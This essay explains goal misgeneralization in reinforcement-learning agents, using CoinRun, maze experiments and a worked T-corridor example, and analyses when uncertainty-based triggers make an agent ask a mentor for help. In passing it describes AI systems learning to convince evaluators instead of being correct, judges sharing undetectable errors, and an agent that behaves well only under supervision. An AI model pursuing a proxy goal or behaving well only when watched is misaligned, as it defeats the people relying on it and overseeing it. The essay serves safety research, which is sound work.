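# Goal misgeneralization and agents that ask for help when uncertain

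## Learned goals, spurious features and agents that ask for help

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game. During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, and the agent learns to reach it reliably. If researchers then put the coin somewhere in the middle, the agent tends to run past it to the wall on the far right, still dodging obstacles.

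A common proposal for making agents safer is to have them ask for help when they are unsure. A person, or a system that knows the task better, then chooses the action. The proposal depends on the agent being unsure when it needs help, but an agent that runs straight to the wrong place may show no sign of uncertainty.

### CoinRun and the moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game for measuring how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts on the far left and must get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach the coin. The level ends if the character touches an obstacle or after 1,000 steps. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A program generates each level from a random seed, so researchers can create as many different levels as they like.

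Agents learn the game by reinforcement learning. A neural network tries actions, and training adjusts the network to make actions that led to reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that takes in the current image of the game and gives a probability to each possible action, such as moving right or jumping. The agent then picks its next action at random according to these probabilities. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained an agent for about two billion steps, after which it failed to complete only about one in 200 ordinary levels.

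Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstration of goal misgeneralization in such agents, as far as they knew. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with the coin in its usual place, then tested it on levels with the coin at a random but reachable spot. The agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and got the same behaviour.

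How often the agent gets the coin is a poor guide to what it is pursuing, because anything that runs right will often reach the coin on the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved and jumped rightwards at random collected it in 55.50%. The researchers thought it plausible that the trained agent owed its small lead to avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they found it jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were presenting their own company's method as a solution, so they had an interest in the standard agent doing badly, though their observations agree with those of the other two groups.

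In CoinRun, getting the coin is the intended goal, the one the designers want the agent to pursue in both training and deployment. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy goal, a different goal that earns the same reward in all or nearly all training situations. A level with the coin in the middle can present a distinguishing situation, where the best action depends on which of the two goals the agent pursues. The change from the old levels to the new ones is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and in deployment.

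Armstrong and colleagues state the definition in terms of two reward functions, R for the intended goal and R′ for the proxy goal. On the training levels, the agent's policy is close to the best policy for both R and R′. On the new levels, it is still close to the best policy for R′ but not for R. This definition is about behaviour. Koch and colleagues likewise attribute a goal to an agent when doing so helps predict what the agent will do, without assuming that the network explicitly represents that goal.

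Even "reach the right-hand end" only approximately describes what the CoinRun agent learned. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Their training method also gives the network a second output, a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. This estimate was highest just before the wall. So the agent's actions fitted a goal like "move right", while its value estimate fitted one like "get to the wall". The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate across 950 images from different stages of the game.

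Networks trained on CoinRun can still detect coins. Hilton and colleagues found a feature in their network that responded to them. The network's value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because this feature responded to a piece of scenery, a rounded brownish-yellow patch beside a wall, as if it were a coin. On ordinary levels, though, the coin is at the end of the level, so a network can respond to the coin there without its policy seeking coins anywhere else.

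Goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, illustrates a loss of skill with a CoinRun agent whose capabilities fail when the image contrast changes. Such an agent causes accidents, but an agent that misgeneralizes its goal keeps its skills and can use them to bring about the wrong outcome, and it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

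The reward in CoinRun was not at fault either. The agent received reward only for collecting coins, and it scores poorly on the new levels by that same measure. When designers specify the wrong reward, by contrast, the agent typically scores highly for behaviour they dislike.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents in mazes. One was trained with cheese always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another learned to fetch a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, although its training had not made colour a better guide than shape. The preference came from inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well.

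In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that focused on finding keys did well. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The agent had learned the proxy goal of collecting keys, even though this only roughly matched the intended goal in training.

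These games are small, and Koch and colleagues trained all their agents with one algorithm, the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization). The experiments show that the failure happens, but they don't estimate how often it would happen in a richer task.

### Spurious features and underspecification

Image classifiers have no goals in any ordinary sense, but they go wrong in a related way when they rely on spurious features. These are features of the input that predict the right answer in training but not after conditions change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs. It relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had used the ink to mark lesions they judged cancerous. In the clinic, the network would be helping to make that judgment,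 so the ink might not be there.

The ink was useful in training, perhaps because the doctor who drew it knew things that the photograph did not show. A network that ignored the ink would have scored worse on photographs from the same source, so the training data favoured the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues were concerned with a different problem, in which the data favour neither the right solution nor the wrong one.

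"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes how training data can fit several learned solutions equally well, even though these solutions behave differently on new inputs. It compares this underspecification to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 is solved by 3 and 7 and also by 9 and 1, and nothing in the equation favours either pair. Training still produces one solution, and which one can depend on choices that developers make for convenience, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting weights.

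To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in such choices and confirmed that they did equally well on fresh data from the training source. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one aspect of a network's behaviour, and found that the networks behaved differently from one another. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The usual test set, drawn at random from the same source as the training data, could not have revealed these differences, since all the networks do well on it.

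CoinRun is underspecified in just this way. A policy that seeks the coin and a policy that seeks the right-hand end collect the same reward on the training levels, and a million further levels of the same kind would not tell them apart. Koch and colleagues make the connection themselves: with the data silent, goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in CoinRun if the inductive bias of the training method does not happen to match what the designers intended. (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) turns this kind of ambiguity between goals into a formal condition.)

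D'Amour and colleagues' networks could behave differently when trained with a new seed, but the CoinRun agents of three separate groups all learned to move right. Three groups are not a systematic test of seeds. However, if the preference for this proxy goal is as strong as their results suggest, training the agent five times may produce the same mistake five times.

The obvious remedy is to train on levels with the coin in other places. For this to work, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes that developers can train in situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, and that a reliable reward for the intended goal is available there. Asking for help is meant for cases where no such situation turns up before deployment, so the agent first faces one without having trained for it.

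### How an agent asks for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, built an ask-for-help scheme for CoinRun whose parts are typical. At each step of the game:

1. The policy takes in the current image and gives a probability to each action.
2. A formula computes a score from those probabilities, from the image, or from the network's internal encoding of the image. The score stands for how unsure the agent is.
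3. The ask trigger, which is the rule that decides when to ask, compares the score with a threshold.
4. If the score is on the safe side, the agent carries out its own action. If not, the mentor (the person or system that answers the request) supplies an action, and the agent carries out that one instead.

The designers have only the training levels to set the threshold from. Suppose the score is the probability of the agent's most probable action. Trinh and colleagues recorded this number at every step while the agent played ordinary levels, then used percentiles of the recorded values as thresholds. If the 20th percentile is 0.55, an agent that gives jumping right a probability of 0.90 will jump without asking, and an agent whose most probable action has a probability of 0.40 will ask. With this threshold, the agent will ask at about one step in five on levels like the training ones. A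 lower percentile takes up less of the mentor's time but increases the risk. The right balance depends on the application, so the researchers did not include a penalty for asking in the reward and compared methods at equal rates of asking.

Other schemes use the same approach with different components. *ENCP* (2026) concerns agents that navigate by following written instructions. Its score is the size of a prediction set, a list of actions meant to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. The agent defers when the list is longer than the threshold. *YRC-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for deciding when an agent should act alone and when an expert should take over. It pairs a novice policy with an expert policy in several games and in simulated robotic manipulation.

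The mentors in these experiments are better than any a real deployment is likely to have. Trinh and colleagues' mentor is a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins. Most of the experts in *YRC-Bench* also learned in the test environments, and those for the robotic tasks are hand-written programs with guaranteed success rates. In *ENCP*, the simulator itself always supplies the correct action. This is a reasonable simplification for testing whether agents ask at the right time, but it leaves out human mentors who are tired or mistaken.

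The training data cannot show whether the designers wanted the coin or the right-hand end, but a good mentor knows, so the agent does not need to find out. It only needs to notice when the two goals call for different actions. This is much less demanding than inferring the intended goal, so asking for help might work even when training has left the goal open.

The score also has to respond to the right sort of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. If an enemy in a game turns round at random, neither further training nor a mentor can help the agent predict the turn. A policy may also divide its probability between two jumps because both clear the gap, and this indecision is harmless. When the coin has been moved, the agent lacks a fact about what the designers want, which they could supply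 in a sentence. *INSIGHT* (2025), a help trigger for robots, computes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately and feeds both into another network, which returns a help score between 0 and 1.

Three scores are common:

- The spread of the action probabilities: the agent asks when no action stands out, as in the example with the threshold of 0.55.
- Disagreement in an ensemble, meaning several networks trained on the same task, such as the five separately initialised agents that *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) uses in a simplified CoinRun.
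- Novelty of the input: a novelty detector scores how unlike the training data an image is, and the agent asks when the image is strange enough.

These scores are only indirect signs that the agent's goal differs from the intended one. Each could stay low in a situation where the two goals call for different actions, or rise for unrelated reasons, such as an awkward ledge. Researchers can test this with the CoinRun agent by moving the coin to the middle of the level and checking whether the score rises before the agent runs past it.

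## When training rewards two goals equally

Just as a classifier can learn to rely on a spurious feature of a picture, an agent can learn to go to the wrong place if two places always coincide in training. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so an agent could learn to go to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

### A corridor with one turn

In a simple example, an agent walks up the stem of a T-shaped corridor to the junction and turns into the left or right arm. It cannot turn back, and the level ends when it reaches the end of the arm. The designers want it to collect a coin, so only reaching the coin earns a reward, which is 1. In every training level, the coin lies at the end of the right arm, next to the exit. The levels differ in other ways, including the bends along the stem, so the agent gets plenty of practice turning both left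 and right. After deployment, it enters a corridor with the coin at the end of the left arm and the exit still at the end of the right.

The intended goal is to reach the coin, and the proxy goal is to reach the exit. Each row of the table shows the best turn at the junction for an agent with one of these goals. The last two columns show the return (the total reward over the level) for that turn, first when reaching the coin earns the reward and then when reaching the exit does.

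| Level | Goal the agent pursues | Best turn | Return if the coin earns 1 | Return if the exit earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: coin right, exit right | Coin | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Training: coin right, exit right | Exit | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Deployment: coin left, exit right | Coin | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Deployment: coin left, exit right | Exit | Right | 0 | 1 |

In training, an agent that pursues the exit collects every coin, so it scores as well as an agent that pursues the coin. In the deployment level, both agents walk up the stem, then go in different directions at the junction, and the one heading for the exit earns nothing by the designers' standard. The junction is the only situation in the level where the two goals lead to different actions.

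### A proof that training can produce the wrong goal

Friedl, Ward and colleagues generalize this kind of example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe a goal by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A policy is optimal for a utility function if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Let U be the utility function developers reward in training, and let Ũ be some other utility function. Let S be the set of distributions available for training, where a distribution specifies which conditions the agent may meet and how likely each one is.

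The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if the two functions have the same set of optimal policies for every distribution in S. In the corridor, U is 1 for reaching the coin and Ũ is 1 for reaching the exit. While the coin and exit are both on the right, the optimal policies for either function are exactly those that walk up the stem and turn right.

Ambiguity would do no harm if pursuing Ũ led to good results everywhere, so Friedl and colleagues add a second condition. Ũ must substantially diverge from U, meaning that on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. They do not quantify "very suboptimal". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out a similar gap in the definition by Langosco and colleagues, which requires the agent's reward to be low without specifying how low. The corridor example is clear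 because the agent earns 0 where it could have earned 1. For a deployed system that does most of its job well, someone would have to set the threshold.

Much as in the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, goal misgeneralization means that the agent's policy is optimal for U on every training distribution, but on some new distributions it is optimal for another function Ũ and very suboptimal for U.

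Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1 concerns training methods that may produce any agent whose behaviour is optimal for U throughout training. If the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such a method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. The proof is short, and the corridor shows each step:

1. Imagine an agent that is perfect at reaching the exit in every corridor, including corridors that no developer has built. Such an agent exists as a mathematical object, since it only has to follow an exit-optimal policy in each set of conditions.
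2. In the training corridors, every policy that is optimal for the exit is also optimal for the coin. The imagined agent therefore collects every coin in training.
3. This makes it one of the agents that the training method may produce.
4. Because Ũ substantially diverges from U, there is a distribution on which every exit-optimal policy does very badly at collecting coins. Corridors with the coin on the left are an example. The imagined agent follows such a policy there, so it misgeneralizes its goal.

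The distribution in step 4 must lie outside S, because inside S the exit-optimal policies are also the best ones for the coin.

Step 2 uses only half of the ambiguity condition, that every policy optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U. The reverse need not hold. Suppose the designers want the agent to collect coins and do not mind how long it takes, while the proxy goal is to reach the exit as fast as possible. A slow policy that collects every coin is then optimal for the intended goal but not for the proxy, so the environment is no longer ambiguous by the definition. The proof still works because an agent that takes the fastest route to the exit also collects every coin in training.

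Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to training for honesty, but it covers any task. How many real tasks meet its conditions is a separate question. Researchers arranged the coincidence in CoinRun, but in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives an example where it arises without being arranged. Developers train a robot to make coffee on a work surface that only ever holds mugs and ingredients. In deployment, there is a vase on it. Because there were no vases in training, the training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Langosco and colleagues also expect opportunities for goal misgeneralization to be common. Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to give the agent robust skills, and a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not later. They think almost every real-world problem requires the first, and that complex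 environments commonly contain the second. This is a judgement, and their experiments do not measure it.

### What changes when a classifier becomes an agent

A classifier learns from a right answer for every picture, but the agent in the corridor gets a single reward at the end of the arm, with no separate mark for its turn at the junction. This delay can make a proxy goal useful during learning. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that provide reward more often than the intended goal does, and they compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people tend to care more about food and love. The researchers also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy.

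An agent's mistakes can compound because its actions affect what it meets later, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Shah and colleagues show this in *Goal Misgeneralization* with a grid world where an agent gains reward for collecting apples, loses it for colliding with monsters, and can collect shields for protection. They trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around and shields are worth collecting, then let it play for 200 steps. Agents often caused the distribution shift themselves by destroying the monsters. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

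In another of their grid worlds, the agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. The agent learned while it acted, and its environment was never reset. Early on, getting better at chopping earned it more reward. By the time it was good at chopping, it had cut down every tree in most of its environments, and it earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back.

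A skilled agent with the wrong goal can do worse than one that does nothing. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could learn by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent kept following the bot even though its observations included its past rewards, which were evidence of the mistake.

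### Bad rewards and clumsy agents

A different problem arises when designers reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, calls this goal misspecification. In the experiment it gives as an example, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

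In the corridor, misspecification would mean that the designers mistakenly wrote a reward for reaching the exit. The mistaken reward and the correct one agree on every training level, so training would produce the same agent with either. They differ only in deployment, where the agent that turns right scores 1 under the mistaken reward and 0 under the correct one. Checking the reward for errors is worthwhile, but here it could not have changed what the agent learned.

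An agent that gets stuck against the wall at the junction has a different problem, since it reaches neither the coin nor the exit. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to distinguish this kind of failure from misgeneralization. They compare how likely the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how likely it would be if it were a "device", meaning a policy that does not aim at anything. They tried this in a small grid world. For a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when the researchers moved its starting point, the probability was 0.07.

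Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they judge by whether a little extra training or prompting would make it succeed there. The corridor agent therefore needs practice at turning left. If it had only ever turned right, it might fail to reach a coin on the left because it lacked the skill.

### How far inductive bias decides the goal

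Lemma 1 shows that the bad outcome is possible but doesn't give its probability. The training method may also produce an agent that pursues the coin in every corridor, and nothing in the proof makes that agent less likely than the one that pursues the exit. Real training methods have inductive biases, and if these reliably favoured coins over exits, training would never produce the wrong agent.

Friedl and colleagues allow for this by defining a training method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Their premise therefore depends on what the developers know as well as on the method. A helpful bias lets developers avoid the lemma's conclusion only if they have grounds for relying on it. Training scores cannot provide those grounds because both agents score the same, so developers would need other evidence of which goals their methods tend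 to favour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how stable such preferences are. They returned to Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, in which agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Using a smaller maze, they trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem, as in the original experiment. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem.

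The likely explanation is that the network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can use either to find a yellow line. An agent that relied on the green channel would tend to go for a green line, which an agent that relied on the red channel would not see. When the researchers used black backgrounds and made a new batch of 100 agents choose between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Some of the agents had apparently learned something closer to "whatever shows up in the green channel" than to "yellow things" or "lines", the two goals the designers might have worried about.

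Rare exceptions are harder to anticipate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found several that each behaved unlike any other. One was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained and examined 20 agents would probably miss a tendency that appears in one out of 512.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's learned preferences from its training. Their agents learned to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Some were then trained in a second stage on a different object. Brown and Young trained 108 agents this way and another 190 with a distracting second object in the maze. They tested each agent for 100 episodes on each of 276 pairs of objects, which included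 a colour and two shapes that had never appeared as goals.

The agents' choices in these unfamiliar situations were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent gave more weight to that feature and less to what was new about the second goal.

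Their model for predicting these preferences treats an object's value to the agent as the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a fixed level, about 1.43 with the numbers they fitted. Colour and shape share each increase according to how readily the network picks up each feature. For a red cross, about a third goes to red and two-thirds to the cross shape. If neither has any value at the start, the shape ends up with a value of about 0.97. If earlier training has already given red a value of 1, the red cross needs only another 0.43, of which the shape gets about 0.29, so the agent values red crosses mainly for their colour.

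The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, and it identified the preferred object in 87.71% of the pairs, again leaving out near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.28%, so an agent's earlier training matters. Ignoring the order of the stages lowered accuracy only slightly, to 87.10%. The full model's accuracy fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young compared only an agent's choices between the two objects, disregarding how often it reached neither. These percentages are for the same agents used to fit the model, but its error hardly rose when the researchers held back a quarter of the training histories and predicted those.

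This is evidence that learned goals follow patterns, and that the goals that fit the training data are not all equally likely. But developers can't yet rely on it much. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so we can learn little from their data about the differences between seeds that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. They also used one type of network, one training algorithm and one family of mazes. Agents mostly favoured shape in one study and colour in the other. Both groups trained maze agents with PPO, but their networks, images and objects differed. If differences of that size can reverse the bias, a developer could not safely apply a finding from one maze to another, let alone to a different kind of task.

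The lemma is also too narrow, because it assumes that agents behave optimally throughout training and that the goals fit the training data equally well. An agent can learn the wrong goal when neither condition holds. In the grid world with monsters, the 25-step agent earned reward for eating some apples but never for picking up a shield. Shah and colleagues note that this was enough information to tell the goals apart. The agent still overvalued shields, because doing so worked well enough in training.

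### Whether the agent has a goal at all

Plaut, one of the researchers behind the mentor experiments in CoinRun, doubts that we can safely assume a network contains something identifiable as its goal. He notes that nobody can directly observe an agent's "true internal goal", and that the idea may not even be coherent. Researchers can examine a network's internal state, but inferring a goal from it takes a good deal of interpretation. For example, the CoinRun agent's actions fitted one proxy goal, while its value estimates fitted another.

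Plaut's answer is to define the problem by behaviour. People ultimately care about what the agent does, and a wrong goal matters because it predicts bad behaviour later. The question is then whether good behaviour in one situation carries over to others. He applies this even to an agent that behaves well only while people are supervising it. The end of supervision is a distribution shift, and the agent's good behaviour does not carry over. Researchers can test such claims without first settling what is inside the network. Plaut does not want to abandon goals altogether, because he sees a significant difference between an agent that tries to be safe and fails and one that does not try.

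A purely behavioural definition has its own weakness, because any behaviour is optimal for some utility function. An agent that keeps bumping into the wall at the junction, for example, is optimal for the goal of bumping into walls. Taken literally, the definition by Friedl and colleagues would count this agent as pursuing a different goal, and so would not distinguish misgeneralization from clumsiness. Shah and colleagues avoid this by requiring a non-trivial task at which the agent does nearly as well as possible, though they leave "non-trivial" to the reader's judgement. The comparison of agents with devices is more exact, but Langosco and colleagues concede that it is hard to know in advance how likely each goal is, and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large environments.

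Brown and Young's results give the word "goal" some practical content. If a set of scores predicts nearly nine in ten of an agent's choices between objects it has never seen together, saying that the agent wants some objects more than others is a useful summary, whatever the network contains. The corridor example assumes even less, only that two policies that earned full reward in training turn in opposite directions when the coin is on the left. To ask for help in time, an agent has to detect that difference at the junction, before it turns.

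## Why an agent pursuing the wrong goal may be confident

A short argument concludes that the agent in the T-shaped corridor will turn right, towards the exit and away from the coin, without asking for help. The argument has three premises:

1. The training data fit the intended goal and the proxy goal equally well.
2. The ask trigger has nothing to work with except the training data, the trained network and the current input.
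3. Training has settled on one of the two goals.

If the agent has learned in training to pursue the exit rather than the coin, it turns right with high confidence. Its score doesn't cross the threshold for requesting help, so it doesn't ask the mentor about the coin.

In CoinRun, the goals fit equally well and the trigger has limited inputs because of how researchers set up the game. The conclusion also requires training to settle on one goal, and whether it does depends on how networks learn.

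### Two worlds with the same training

Imagine two teams of developers training agents in the same corridors, where the coin and the exit are always together. One team wants its agent to reach the coin and rewards it for that, while the other wants its agent to reach the exit and rewards that. Both teams use the same network and random seed, and every action earns the same reward for both, so they end up with identical agents. Suppose these agents head for the exit. Each team then puts its agent in a corridor with the coin on the left and the exit on the right.

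The trigger for asking for help has the same information available whichever of the two goals the developers intended, so its score is the same and can't indicate which one it was.

| At the junction | Developers wanted the coin | Developers wanted the exit |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger fires | The agent asks a necessary question | The agent asks a needless question |
| The trigger does not fire | The agent turns the wrong way | The agent turns the right way without help |

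Randomizing the trigger doesn't solve this problem. If it fires with probability p, the agent makes a mistake in the coin world with probability 1 − p and asks a needless question in the exit world with probability p. These two error rates always add up to 1, so the trigger does no better than one that fires at random without using any information about the corridor.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a similar result about panels of AI judges that score the answers of other AI systems. Suppose three judges each give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5, with all three judges overrating it by 3. In both cases the scores are the same and the judges agree perfectly. More generally, lowering the true quality by some amount and raising every judge's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. Nobody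 can therefore detect an error that all the judges share from the scores alone, without further assumptions about the errors or an outside check like the one the mentor provides for the agent in the corridor.

### Noticing a conflict without resolving it

By the two-worlds argument, the trigger must behave the same way in both worlds, but it could fire in both. For example, an agent could remember that both goals fit its training. At the junction, it would work out the best turn for each goal: left for the coin and right for the exit. Because these differ, it would ask for help. In the training corridors, the best turn is right for both goals, so it would carry on without asking.

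This agent decides when to ask for help using only the training data, the network and the current input, and it leaves the choice of goal to the mentor. As a result, it asks a needless question in the exit world, which is acceptable if questions do much less harm than mistakes.

The agent can't work out the intended goal, because both goals fit its training equally well and its inputs are limited, but neither fact prevents it from asking for help in time. The argument that it will stay silent requires training to have settled on one goal so completely that nothing the help trigger measures retains the other. Otherwise, the agent could walk to the exit while part of its network still responded to a coin on the left, and a trigger connected to that part could fire.

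Keeping rival goals also causes a problem, because far more than two goals fit the training data. If every training corridor has grey walls, for example, the goal "reach the coin if the walls are grey, and otherwise stand still" fits perfectly. An agent that kept every such goal would find a conflict whenever anything changed, and would ask for help when it saw a blue wall. It needs a way to separate plausible goals from implausible ones. The training data can't provide one, since they fit all these goals equally well, so it has to come from the developers or from the inductive bias of the training method.

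### How training settles on one goal

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how an image classifier can come to rely on a spurious feature. Once the network can use the feature to label most examples correctly and confidently, the loss on those examples flattens out, leaving little signal to make the network learn the intended feature.

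With the usual loss for a two-way choice, each example pushes the network's output in proportion to the probability the network still gives the wrong answer. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the push becomes fifty times weaker. PPO, the algorithm used to train the CoinRun agents, behaves similarly. It adjusts the policy according to how much better or worse an action turned out than the value function predicted, so it changes the policy little when nearly every level ends with the expected reward.

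*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also describes training as a greedy process, in which networks learn the simplest features first and never revise them. Brown and Young see a similar effect in their maze agents, which neglected what was new about a second goal that shared a feature with the first.

The design of the network also affects which feature it learns to rely on. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes classifiers trained on collages of two small images, a handwritten digit and a photograph. Either image was enough to predict the label. Changing the activation function, the simple formula that each unit of the network applies to its input, could make the network rely more on the digit or more on the photograph.

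To find these functions, though, they used extra data in which they had chosen which image mattered. They could not have worked out which way to shift the preference from the ambiguous collages alone. The network also remained less accurate on the photographs than a network trained on unambiguous photographs, so changing the preference did not fully undo the effect of the easier feature.

Not every agent settles on one feature. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered their maze agents a red line and a yellow gem, several had no preference and still navigated well. They were not necessarily in doubt, since an agent that values both objects can walk confidently to whichever is nearer. The experiment recorded which object each agent reached first and didn't measure how sure the agent was of each step.

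### A 2% doubt at the junction

Suppose an agent does keep both goals, and before training it gives the exit a probability of 0.98 and the coin 0.02. The odds are then 49 to 1 in favour of the exit. These invented numbers illustrate what training data can and cannot change.

To update its odds by Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies them by the probability of the new data if the exit is the goal, divided by the probability of the same data if the coin is the goal. In a training corridor, turning right is rewarded under either goal, so this ratio is 1. After a million training corridors, the odds are still 49 to 1 in favor of the exit, which is a confidence of 0.98. If the agent asks for help only when its confidence drops below 0.95, it won't ask.

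Networks don't literally apply Bayes' rule, and more data can change which feature they prefer. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains this by treating learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, made up of a rule and corrections for its mistakes. With enough data, a complicated rule that makes fewer mistakes can give a shorter total description than a simple one. But in the corridor, the coin rule and the exit rule both make no mistakes, so more data give no reason to switch. If the proxy fitted slightly less well than the intended goal, more data could lead the network to prefer the intended goal.

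A deeper problem is that the 0.98 represents the training method's inductive bias towards the exit, not how often developers want agents to go there. If nine in ten developers who put coins in corridors want the agent to collect them, an agent that used that frequency would give the exit only 0.10. An agent that takes its own bias as evidence of what people want will be more confident than it should be.

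Even 2% doubt can be a good reason to ask. Suppose a wrong turn costs 1,000, a question costs 1, and the mentor is always right. Turning right without asking has an expected cost of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the agent should ask. In general, it should ask when its doubt exceeds the cost of a question divided by the cost of a mistake:

- If a mistake costs 10, asking pays when confidence is below 0.90.
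- If a mistake costs 20, the threshold is 0.95.
- If a mistake costs 1,000, the threshold is 0.999.

The threshold should therefore depend on the stakes. In CoinRun, Trinh and colleagues used percentile thresholds that don't vary with how much damage a mistake would do.

A stricter threshold helps only if the score reflects the 2% doubt. Many triggers compute the score from the policy's action probabilities, and training may have raised the probability of turning right to 0.9999. That is above even the threshold of 0.999, so the agent would turn without asking.

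### Confidence about the action, the goal and the surroundings

An agent can be confident about its next action, its goal, or being in a familiar place, and it may be confident about one of these but not the others. The agent in the table treats both goals as possible and gives the coin a 2% chance of being the right one.

| Corridor | Doubt about the goal | Doubt about the best turn | Unfamiliar features |
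|---|---|---|---|
| Coin right, exit right, grey walls | 2% | 0% | None |
| Coin right, exit right, blue walls | 2% | 0% | Wall colour |
| Coin left, exit right, grey walls | 2% | 2% | Position of the coin |

The agent needs help only in the corridor with the coin on the left. It is equally unsure about the goal in all three corridors, so a trigger based on that doubt alone would fire in all of them or in none. A novelty detector might react more strongly to blue walls than to the moved coin, making the agent ask for help in the wrong corridor. In this example, a trigger based on doubt about the best turn would fire only in the corridor with the coin on the left, because the two goals require different turns there.

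An agent that has settled on the exit as its goal is certain of that goal and of the best turn in each of these corridors, so only the unfamiliar features can warn it that something is wrong. The argument that the agent will not ask for help is therefore incomplete, because its premises don't imply that the corridor looks familiar. A novelty detector can fire even when the policy is certain, provided it registers a large enough change.

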